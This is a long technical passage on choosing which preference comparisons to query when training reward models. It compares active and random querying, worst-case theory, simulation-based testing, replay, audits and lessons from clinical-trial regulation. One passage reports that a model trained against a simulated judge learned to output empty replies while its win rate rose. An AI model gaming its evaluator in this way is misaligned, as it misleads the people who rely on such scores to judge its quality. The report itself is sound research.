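In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Their system kept three reward models, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and requested comparisons of those on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this disagreement rule, they also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 computer-generated answers per robot task and 5,500 per game. They report that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance".

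The timing of queries also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model had no data on situations the learner reached later. In Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues called their query rule a crude approximation. They wrote that a learner would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the answer, citing a 2016 workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues.

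Later tests of disagreement rules were also mixed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), such a rule helped a simulated robot arm learn to open a drawer but made no difference in some other tasks. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on a simulated running task, most clearly when the learner started with 50 random questions. The paper suggests that 25 were too few to train a useful set of models, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active querying. If so, an active rule helps only after the learner can estimate its own uncertainty and before it has learned most of what it needs.

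Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested query rules on simulated raters with various flaws, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or paying more attention to the end of each clip. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, two uncertainty-based rules did better than random questions over ten runs, but a rule that spread its questions evenly over the available clips did not. When raters could call two clips equally good, the uncertainty-based rules got more of these answers than the other rules and still led to more learning. This fits the earlier calculation that close comparisons are the most informative, although Lee and colleagues stress that the effects of such design choices vary between tasks.

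Active querying can also bring a small gain compared with other choices. In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), asking about the most uncertain pairs gave a modest improvement, but random questions achieved most of the possible performance. With a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more.

### Doubt that an answer can reduce

Some of these differences may come from how the rules measure uncertainty. A learner can be unsure how someone will answer because it has too little data, or because people really are evenly split. More answers help only with the first problem. One measure that separates the two is information gain:

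information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction),

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. The table shows three pairs of replies, with two reward models' predictions of how likely people are to prefer the first reply.

| Predictions of the two models | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
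|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 5% and 95% | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

A rule that uses only entropy treats all three pairs alike. A rule that checks whether the models pick different winners can't distinguish the second pair from the third, although an answer about the third is expected to provide about 100 times as much information. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is part of a line of work on choosing questions by their expected information.

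Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared all three kinds of rule with choosing questions at random. They used five methods for estimating uncertainty and 12 simulated control and navigation tasks, each with 60 computer-generated answers after a small starting set. They scored each run by how quickly the reward model learned to predict preferences that were not in its training data.

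In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing questions by information gain rather than at random clearly helped three of the five methods. Scores on their scale rose by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks and by 0.03 to 0.04 for the other two. Their own method, which tracks uncertainty in only 200 combinations of a network's weights, improved by 0.01, which could have been chance. The fifth method scored slightly worse with active questions than with random ones. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by entropy or disagreement instead, the two methods that learned best did no better than with random questions.

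Their figures also imply that their own method with random questions beat the ensemble with active questions by about 0.04. Replacing the ensemble with a better way of fitting the reward model therefore helped more than choosing better questions for it. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods led to similar performance, so better predictions of preferences did not noticeably improve behaviour.

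### Random pairs for language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests one active rule on language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used an online version of direct preference optimization, in which the model being trained keeps generating new replies for a judge to compare. The active rule has two steps:

1. It keeps the prompts for which the model's own replies are least predictable.
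2. Among replies to those prompts, it requests labels for the pairs whose predicted rewards differ most.

The second step picks the pairs about which the model is most confident, which is odd for a rule based on uncertainty and the reverse of ADPO's query rule. If the judge contradicts a confident prediction, the model gets a large correction, but if the predictions are reasonably accurate, the judge will usually confirm them.

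The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. The experiments covered 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, with three runs of each rule. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six in which the judge was a version of GPT-5. With these judges, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rates were 53% to 58% under the random rule and 49% to 52% under the active rule. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting model, so training on the active rule's labels barely improved the model in these cases.

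The active rule looked better in some settings where training was unstable. With a judge called Beaver, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 percentage points on general ability tests after training on random pairs, but gained 0.06 with the active rule. The spread of the three random runs is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. This is weak evidence of a difference between the rules, because if each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing under either rule, all three active runs would still have a 30% chance of avoiding collapse. On another dataset, the active rule also had large average losses, including 9.42 points for a Llama model that gained 1.11 with random pairs.

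The active rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. Whether this matters depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human labels cost about $36. If a query rule had multiplied that computing bill by 20, it would have cost $475 more and saved at most $36. Three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved half an hour of a lawyer's time, but this rule did not reliably save any labels.

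### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues achieved a much more favourable result, a tenfold saving in labels with a 9-billion-parameter model. Their method differs from conventional training in several ways, and their comparison of four algorithms helps to separate the effects of these differences.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the replies | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random replies |
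| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Two random replies |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 comparisons | Two of sixteen replies, chosen at random |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 comparisons | The two of sixteen on which 100 reward models disagree most |

The tenfold saving is the difference between the first algorithm and the last. Part of it comes from online training, which lets raters compare replies from the current model instead of the starting model. The algorithms before the last one choose pairs at random and still did much better than offline training.

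Asghari and colleagues first had to stop the model's performance from suddenly falling after a certain number of batches of online training. The training signal for a reply was its estimated chance of winning minus one half, so if one reply had a 70% chance of beating another, the signals were +0.2 and −0.2. They added a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to both signals. A nudge of 0.01, for example, would change them to +0.21 and −0.19. This prevented the fall and worked better than using a lower learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model. The information-directed algorithm builds on the online algorithm and also uses the nudge, so the nudge can't explain why it did better than the online one.

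The difference between the last two algorithms is therefore the best measure of what the query rule contributed. Asghari and colleagues call this difference an enormous gain, but the tenfold figure is for the whole method. The comparison is also imperfect. The information-directed algorithm has a slightly larger reward model, although the same change to the final layers did not help the other algorithms. It also seems to train the language model directly on the selected pair, so more varied pairs might improve that training too.

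One example shows how choosing pairs of replies at random can waste a rater's answer. The prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The reward models disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A rater who compares the first pair can reveal little more than a preference about wording.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It is sensitive to small errors in the curves' slopes. The gain rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if the matching number of offline labels grows as the number of online labels raised to an exponent of roughly 2.2. If the exponent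 were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold. The projection also assumes that both methods would eventually approach a 100% win rate.

### Reconciling the two results

The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different things.

| | *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen | Largest predicted difference in reward | Most disagreement between reward models |
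| Source of the uncertainty estimate | One language model's probabilities | 100 small networks added to a reward model |
| Main comparison | Random pairs with online training | Offline training |
| Training data | 10,000 examples | Up to 200,000 prompts |
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Main result | Win rate with equal labels | Labels needed for an equal win rate |

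The results differ less than the last row suggests. Suppose that, with offline training, ten times as many labels reduce the share of lost comparisons by only a tenth, which raises a 70% win rate to 73%. One paper could report that gain as a small improvement in quality and another as a tenfold reduction in the labels needed.

The choice of rule seems the most likely cause of the different results. The rule that failed relies on a single model's confidence, while the disagreement rule, which succeeded, selects pairs that the existing data leave unsettled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* instead suggests that modern language models already know so much from their initial training that the choice of questions hardly matters. That probably isn't the main explanation, since the 9-billion-parameter model had also been through extensive initial training and still benefited from active querying. Testing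 the disagreement rule in the smaller study's setup would help to settle this. The results so far support only the claim that one active rule failed and another succeeded, not a general preference for active or random questions.

### A case in which random questions fail

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proved that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a learner with a large error. Its example has N prompts, each with two replies, A and B. The reward is a weighted sum of two known features, and the true weights are α × (½, √3/2). A's features minus B's are (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where they are (−½, √3/2). A's reward is therefore α/2 higher than B's on every prompt.

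The learner then goes wrong as follows:

1. It asks about T random prompts. If T is much smaller than N, it probably misses the odd one.
2. Das and colleagues set α/2 to ln(N − 1), which makes A so much better that every answer probably favours A.
3. The weights that best fit these answers, among those no larger overall than the true weights, are (α, 0). They ignore the second feature because no answer involved it.
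4. On the odd prompt, the first feature favours B, so the learner chooses B and loses α/2.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 questions, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the odd prompt is 9.2 units of reward.

This is compatible with random questions doing well in experiments, because the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.001 units, which a test of average win rate would never detect. The worst prompt matters to an operator if it represents, say, the rare customer who reports a dangerous fault. The failure also depends on a small budget, since a learner that asked 46,000 random questions would have a 99% chance of asking about the odd prompt.

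Das and colleagues' method, APO, selects the prompt and pair of replies for which its estimate is least certain. In this example, it would select the odd prompt by its second question at the latest, since the other prompts give no information about the second feature. If the first two answers both favoured A, the best-fitting weights would equal the true ones, a result that 100 random questions usually can't produce.

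However, APO's general guarantee does not establish that it succeeds here; one has to work through the example to see that. The guarantee limits the loss on the worst prompt to the order of √(κd/T), where d is the number of features and κ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Here κ is about 100 million, so even ignoring the bound's other factors, it falls below 9.2 only after more than two million questions. APO can recognize the odd prompt only because it knows the relevant features in advance. A language model's internal features might not distinguish that prompt from the rest.

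Das and colleagues tested a simplified version of APO on two small language models. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the labels predicted preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. In both experiments, the final model's replies won about 60% of the time against those of a model trained on random questions. For the second experiment, they built a training set in which more than half of the pairs had similar rewards, to show the value of careful selection. The result shows that APO can help with such a dataset, but not how common such datasets are.

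### Models in place of raters

Both studies of large language models used models as raters. Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulated rater to train the model and to grade it, so the model could have raised its win rate partly by exploiting the simulator's quirks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme example, which human raters would presumably have noticed. During one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's replies became shorter until all 16 sampled replies were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

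Lee and colleagues give good reasons to simulate raters. Testing many algorithms on people is slow, and nobody knows a person's true reward function, so the results can't be scored exactly. But simulation may favour active rules, because these rules change which questions raters see. A typical simulated rater makes more mistakes only when two rewards are close. Real people may also struggle with pairs that are long, unusual or confusing, which an active rule might select more often.

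By a rough calculation, a higher error rate on actively chosen questions could erase the advantage of active querying. Suppose an active rule needs half as many answers as random questioning when both have the same error rate, but people answer 5% of random questions and 20% of active ones incorrectly. For close comparisons, each active answer would then lose more than half its value relative to a random one, so the active rule would need slightly more answers than random questioning.

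Christiano and colleagues used human raters in their main experiments. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as computer-generated ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were better. On most of the games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of computer-generated answers 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven timing may explain the difference. On the game Qbert, the agent trained with human answers failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips were hard to judge. But all the runs with random questions used computer-generated answers, so the study can't show whether the disagreement rule helped with human raters.

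Zhou and Biyik came closer to such a test by repeating their comparison with preferences collected from crowd workers for an earlier project. None of the five active versions beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the workers' preferences well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers disagreed, whereas the methods assume a single set of preferences. If so, no single reward function describes all the workers, and the questions that best identify the assumed one may not be especially useful. The workers had also answered before the experiment began, so the experiment could not show whether people become less accurate when a query rule keeps sending them difficult pairs.

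## How testing can stand in for a proof

Finitely many tests cannot exclude a permanent error, and the case for requiring guarantees rests partly on this fact. But an operator may not need to exclude one. Tests can put an upper bound on how often an error happens, and an error that does little harm may be acceptable if it happens once in a thousand runs.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a query rule settles on the wrong option in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent test runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

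p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Test runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-hundred failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | close to 0 |

*Random Is Hard to Beat* used three runs of each rule per setting, and Tucker and colleagues used 20. Those numbers may be enough to compare averages, but a rule that fails in one run out of 20 on average has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without failing.

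The number of runs needed depends on what a failure costs. A support chatbot that settles on reply B loses up to 1,000 units over 10,000 customers, so a 14% failure rate costs up to 140 units on average and a 1% rate costs up to 10. The operator already spends hundreds of units on judgements, so 300 clean runs would probably be enough reassurance. Simulated runs cost almost nothing, but with real judges, 300 runs of the plan that judges each reply 100 times would cost 120,000 units. Tests on this scale therefore need simulated or recorded feedback.

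The limit applies only to problems like the ones in the test. If every run used success rates of 70% and 60%, the results are weak evidence about rates of 70% and 68%, or about problems with a third reply. A tester can draw new success rates for each run, but the limit then applies to the average over those draws. A rule that always fails on 1% of problems still has a 5% chance of passing 300 such runs, whereas a worst-case bound would cover that 1%.

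Test runs also have to be long enough for a permanent error to raise regret noticeably. The 100-judgement plan picks the wrong reply about 7% of the time. With 1,000 customers, those wrong choices add only about 5 units to an average regret of about 415, so a tester could easily overlook them. With a million customers, they add about 6,800. A test should therefore last as long as the planned use, which can require many rounds, since VPO can stay stuck for 11,000 rounds in the three-reply example.

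For rare failures, it helps to start the simulation in a bad state. Reply A, for example, has a six-in-a-million chance of failing with all of its first ten customers. An ordinary simulation would need about half a million runs to have a 95% chance of including this at least once. The tester can instead begin every run with ten failures for A, measure how much the rule loses before it returns to A, and multiply the average loss by six in a million. This works only for bad states that somebody has thought of.

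In a simulation, the tester knows the true success rates and can see when a rule has settled on the wrong reply. In live use, nobody knows those rates, and the records of a learner stuck on the wrong reply look normal, so detecting the error takes feedback that the rule did not select.

### Why the rule's own averages mislead

Suppose a rule tries reply A once. If A fails, the rule drops it, and if A succeeds, the rule tries it once more. With a true success rate of 70%, there are three possible records:

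| Results for A | Probability | Average in the record |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 30% | 0% |
| A success, then a failure | 21% | 50% |
| Two successes | 49% | 100% |

The expected average is 0.21 × 50% + 0.49 × 100% = 59.5%, more than ten points too low. No single trial is biased. The bias arises because the rule stops collecting data after bad luck but continues after good luck, so only the good luck gets corrected. Pooling the trials from thousands of runs would give 1.19 successes per 1.7 trials, which is 70%, but an operator has just one run.

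Selecting the reply with the highest average can also make that average too high. If two replies each work 65% of the time and judges assess each one 100 times, the reply that comes out ahead will average about 68%. Drug regulators have the same problem with adaptive trials, which change in planned ways as results arrive. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration, warns that choosing the treatment with the largest estimated effect leads to overestimating that effect. It also warns that changing a trial's size in response to early results can more than double the rate of false positives if the analysis ignores the change.

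The FDA draft describes changes over time as perhaps the most concerning problem for trials that send more patients to whichever treatment is doing well. The chatbot could have this problem too. Suppose replies A and B both work for 50% of the first 1,000 customers and 70% of the next 1,000, whose questions are easier. If the rule sends A to half of the first group and, after some early luck, to 90% of the second, A's success rate will be about 63% and B's about 53%. The difference comes entirely from the larger share of A's customers who had easier questions.

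One remedy is to simulate the bias. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) tests a claim about one arm by rerunning the same adaptive design many times on simulated data, using the claimed value for that arm and an estimate for the other. It then checks whether the observed average is unusual among the simulated averages, which contain the same kind of bias. The paper proves that this controls the false positive rate for a two-arm explore-then-commit design as the experiment grows.

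### Replaying recorded feedback

A tester can avoid inventing a simulator by using real records, if whoever collected them chose the options at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, call this replay. The article on the software package *contextual* (2018) sets out the steps, which for the chatbot would be:

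1. Take the next recorded exchange and show the rule the customer's question.
2. Let the rule choose a reply.
3. If the recorded reply is the same, give the rule the recorded result and count the round. If it is different, skip the exchange and tell the rule nothing.

When each reply is chosen at random from K options, every exchange has a 1/K chance of matching the rule's choice, whoever the customer is and whatever the rule has learned so far. The matching exchanges therefore come from a random sample of customers, and the rule learns from them just as it would in live use. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) proves that replay is unbiased if the events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Li and colleagues also compared replay with live tests of several algorithms on Yahoo's front page and found the replay estimates accurate.

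If a rule is penalized for each observation, the tester would reveal a result only when the rule queries it, but would use every matching result to score the rule.

Replay needs K × T recorded events on average to produce T rounds with K options. Tucker and colleagues used Yahoo visits with exactly 20 available articles, so each run of 1,000 rounds needed about 20,000 visits. Clicks are free to record, but the chatbot's operator has to pay for judgements. A single run of 10,000 rounds with two replies would need 20,000 judged exchanges, which would cost the operator 40,000 units to protect at most 1,000. Replay therefore makes more sense for someone who already has a large set of randomly collected judgements.

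Skipping events also distorts time. With 20 articles, the rule is given only one visit in 20, so the news seems to change 20 times as fast as it did. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) explains that more data doesn't solve this, because later visits involve different articles and perhaps different readers. It suggests that this distortion is probably why an algorithm that ignored all information about readers won a public contest scored by replay on Yahoo data.

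If the records are not uniformly random, the tester needs a more general form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. The standard correction is importance weighting, which here uses the old policy's probability of choosing each reply. Suppose an old chatbot sent reply A to 80% of customers with easy problems and 20% of those with hard ones. Both replies solve 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones.

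| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Received reply A | 400 | 100 |
| Successes with A | 360 | 50 |
| Weight (1 / probability of A) | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted successes | 450 | 250 |

Without weights, A seems to work 82% of the time (410 of 500) and B only 58%. With weights, A has 700 successes per 1,000 customers, which is the correct 70%, and B also comes to 70%. The tester has to know the probabilities, and none can be zero. If the old chatbot never sent A to customers with hard questions, no weight can make up for the missing results.

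Weighting is better suited to judging a rule's final policy than the whole learning process. To evaluate a learner over 100 rounds this way, the tester would have to multiply the weights from every round. If the old policy chose between two replies at random, a record that matched the learner's choices in all 100 rounds would have a weight of 2^100, and almost no records would match. Replay avoids this by skipping mismatches, which is valid only if conditions don't change.

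### A random audit

An operator can also reserve a small share of queries for cases chosen at random rather than by the query rule. The polite threats that the moderation tool never queried made up 5% of posts, so a random sample of 59 posts has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a group that makes up 1% of posts, the same chance requires a sample of about 300, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs.

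The audit can measure how well the tool performs only if it stays separate from training. An operator who finds polite threats in the audit should use them to improve the tool, but would then need new random labels to measure the improved tool's performance.

For the chatbot, an audit must also include the reply that the rule has abandoned, because judging reply B more often provides no information about A. The operator could choose the reply at random for 200 of the 10,000 customers and have judges assess all 200 exchanges. The judgements would cost 400 units and the lost successes about 10, and the audit would identify A as the better reply about 93% of the time. This is the 100-judgement plan spread over the whole run, so an operator this small might as well drop the query rule and rely on the audit. Audits are more worthwhile when one sample can be used to check thousands of decisions,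 as in moderation.

An audit could also help show whether people make more mistakes on the questions that an active rule selects, which the experiments on active querying left open. If a second rater answers some of the random questions and some of the selected ones, the operator can compare how often the two raters disagree on each kind. Disagreement isn't the same as error, but a much higher rate on the selected questions would be a sign that simulated raters had made the rule look too good.

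### Checking results as they arrive

An operator running a test will want to look at the results before it ends. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't allow for this. If two replies are equally good and the operator compares them with a 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of finding a false difference at least once is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with unlimited looks it approaches 100%. A query rule that stops as soon as one option seems better has the same problem.

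A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The guarantee therefore holds no matter why the rule stopped when it did. The average may still be biased, but the interval around it is wide enough to allow for that.

The simplest way to build a confidence interval that holds whenever someone looks is to divide the 5% chance of error among all the possible looks. Tucker and colleagues do this with a radius of √(2 ln(2T/δ)/n) after n observations of a single arm. With 10,000 possible looks (T) and a 5% chance of error (δ), the radius after 100 judgements is 0.51. If reply A has succeeded 70 times out of 100, the interval runs from 19% to 100%. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sharper inequality halves the radius to about 25 percentage points, but an ordinary interval would extend only 9 points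 either side.

Most operators don't need to check after every judgement. If they plan five looks in advance, each look can use a 99% interval, and the total chance of error is still at most 5%. The radius after 100 judgements is then about 12 points. The operator can stop only at one of the five looks, but that seems a good trade for a query rule with a fixed budget.

### Simulation in drug regulation

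Regulators of clinical trials have had to decide when simulations are good enough, and their mistakes can be far more serious than a chatbot's. They want to limit the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, usually to 2.5% or 5%. A formula gives this chance for simple trials, but there may be no formula for an adaptive trial that drops treatments or changes its size along the way.

Drug regulators were slow to accept simulation as a substitute for proof. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) recounts that a panel at a 2009 statistics forum in Washington considered it impossible to prove control of false positives by simulation. As of 2018, the European Medicines Agency wanted a special justification for any design that relied on simulation to show this control, particularly if a design with a formula was available.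 In its 2019 guidance, the FDA acknowledged that companies often can't estimate the false positive rate for every possible case. It described the common practice of simulating a grid of plausible values and arguing that the highest rate probably stays within the limit.

The E20 draft comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and existing national guidance remains valid until ICH agrees on a final version. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's account of the June 2026 assembly, does not list E20 among the guidelines adopted as final.

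Under the FDA draft, a company that relies on simulation should:

- specify the rule for changing the trial before it begins
- cover the whole plausible range of assumptions, and justify both the range and the spacing of the grid
- include a benchmark design whose behaviour is well understood
- run enough repetitions, perhaps 100,000 or more per scenario for the false-positive rate
- report the method, the results and their limitations, with the code if it used custom software.

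An estimated error rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points after 100,000 repetitions. After 20, the standard error would be 3.5 points, which is larger than the estimated rate. Most published tests of query rules would fall far short of 100,000 repetitions, although a simulated bandit takes little enough compute to reach that number.

ICH still treats simulation as second best. Its draft E20 guideline notes that nobody can simulate every combination of unknown quantities, even for the simplest trials, and it expects additional justification for designs that depend on simulation. Drug companies and European industry groups object that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than conventional ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

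Designers of health apps use simulation in a similar way before they let a bandit algorithm decide when to send reminders, for example to exercise. They fit a model of users to data from an earlier study, then test candidate algorithms on simulated users, including some who respond less as the reminders accumulate. These tests can reveal bugs and clearly unsuitable algorithms, but the simulated users can behave only in ways the designers included.

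### Turning simulations into a proof

The error rate could be higher between two points on a simulation grid than at either of them. Yang and colleagues cover these gaps with a method they call proof by simulation, which builds on earlier work by Sklar. The method works because a small change in the true success rates changes the probability of any set of results only slightly. The chance that a rule fails therefore also changes only slightly, however complicated the rule is.

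The method has four steps:

1. Choose a limited range for each unknown quantity, and divide the resulting region into small tiles.
2. Simulate the rule many times at one point in each tile, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate there.
3. Increase that limit enough to cover every other point in the tile.
4. Take the highest limit over all the tiles.

The third step uses an inequality called the Tilt-Bound. For a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1, if the failure rate at the simulated point is at most a, then at a distance v it is at most

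a^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2),

where q can be any number from 1 upwards, and the tester picks the one that gives the lowest limit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the error rate at the simulated point is about 1.4%. At a distance of 0.25, the best choice of q is about 12 and the limit is 2.73%, while the true error rate is 2.5%. Pinsker's inequality, a standard alternative, would give about 14%.

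The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. With 100 judgements of each reply, lowering A's success rate from 70% to 69% is a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. If the failure rate is 7% at the simulated point, a normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 11% at the new point. The true rate there is about 9%, and smaller tiles would bring the limit closer to it.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to a trial with three treatments, a control group and up to 800 patients, in which doctors could drop treatments or stop early. They adjusted the trial's decision threshold until the method guaranteed a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, averaged over the randomness in the adjustment, for all success rates between about 27% and 73%. The worst case occurred when two treatments were exactly as good as the control and the third was much worse, because the bad results for the third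 changed how the analysis combined data from the others.

A guarantee of this kind covers the program that people will use, even if the code contains approximations or undiscovered bugs, because the simulations run the same code. This avoids the problem with ADPO, where the theorem was about a different algorithm. The method also works for any bounded quantity, so an operator could use it to limit the share of customers who receive the worse reply, as well as the chance of choosing that reply at the end.

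Its main weakness is the number of tiles it needs. If ten tiles span the range of each success rate, two replies need 100 tiles and ten replies need 10 billion. Checking the trial above, which had four unknown success rates, took 38.6 million tiles, 960 billion simulations and five days on one graphics processor, even though Yang and colleagues used larger tiles wherever errors were rare. Using the smallest tile size everywhere would have taken 281 trillion tiles. Tiles also have to shrink as the learner collects more data, because nearby success rates become easier to tell apart. With 100 times as many judgements per reply, each side of a tile has to be about a tenth as long.

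The method also needs a formula for the probability of each result, and its guarantee holds only within the chosen region. In the example, the false-positive rate rose to about 3.1% when the worst treatment's success rate fell below the chosen range. The method covers models like Bradley–Terry, and three stock replies have only two unknown differences in reward. Applying it to a query rule for three replies therefore seems feasible, but applying it to a reward model with thousands of features does not. Even with three replies, the guarantee would assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as most proofs do.

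### When tests are enough

The drug regulators and Yang and colleagues address trials, not query rules. Some of the conditions below carry over from their work, and the others are inferences from the calculations and failures above.

| Condition for relying on tests | Basis |
|---|---|
| The rule and its settings are fixed before the final test | FDA draft for the rule; inferred for the settings |
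| The tests cover the plausible range of problems | FDA draft; Yang and colleagues |
| The horizon is known and short enough to simulate in full | Inferred from the growing cost of a wrong choice |
| The operator can reverse or afford the errors | Inferred from the failure-rate arithmetic |
| A random audit provides labels that the rule did not choose | Inferred from the failure of uncertainty sampling |
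| The tests include situations in which similar rules have failed | Inferred from the examples of stuck learners |

A tester who tries many settings for a query rule will probably find one that does well only by luck. Suppose ten settings each choose the wrong reply 7% of the time, and the tester runs each one 20 times. There is about a 93% chance that at least one of them has no failures. The tester should therefore choose a setting on one set of runs and measure its performance on another. Some published comparisons of query rules don't fully separate these steps, for instance because they retune a rule for each type of problem.

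For the last condition, testers can draw on earlier failures. They can make the best option fail its first few trials, leave a whole group out of the starting sample, double the noise, or change the success rates halfway through. With preference queries, they can also simulate raters whose disagreements no single set of rewards fits.

The support chatbot can meet all of these conditions. It has two unknown success rates and 10,000 customers, and each error leaves one problem unsolved. Varying both rates in steps of one percentage point gives about 10,000 combinations. At 100,000 runs each, the test takes a billion runs, which is manageable for a rule that needs only a line of arithmetic per decision. The results would be more useful to the operator than the guarantee for Fixed-N, which allows a loss larger than the maximum possible. If conditions might change, a few random checks during live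 use would still be sensible.

Tests are a much weaker substitute for a proof when an error is irreversible. To show that the chance of a fatal error is below one in a million per run, a tester would need about three million clean runs in a simulator that represents the danger correctly. Testers can't rely on failures in live use to correct the simulator, because even one would be unacceptable. An open-ended horizon is also a problem, since the expected loss from a small chance of getting stuck eventually exceeds any fixed amount. Tests are also weaker for a rule published for general use, because its designers can't know which problems other people will apply it to.

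Strategic raters are even harder to test for, because a simulation includes only the lies the tester programmed, whereas a theorem about strategic behaviour can cover every possible lie. But the strategyproofness results of Kleine Buening and colleagues require questions fixed in advance, so they don't apply to an active query rule either. An operator who expects manipulation may have to ask a fixed set of questions and give up some of the savings from active querying.
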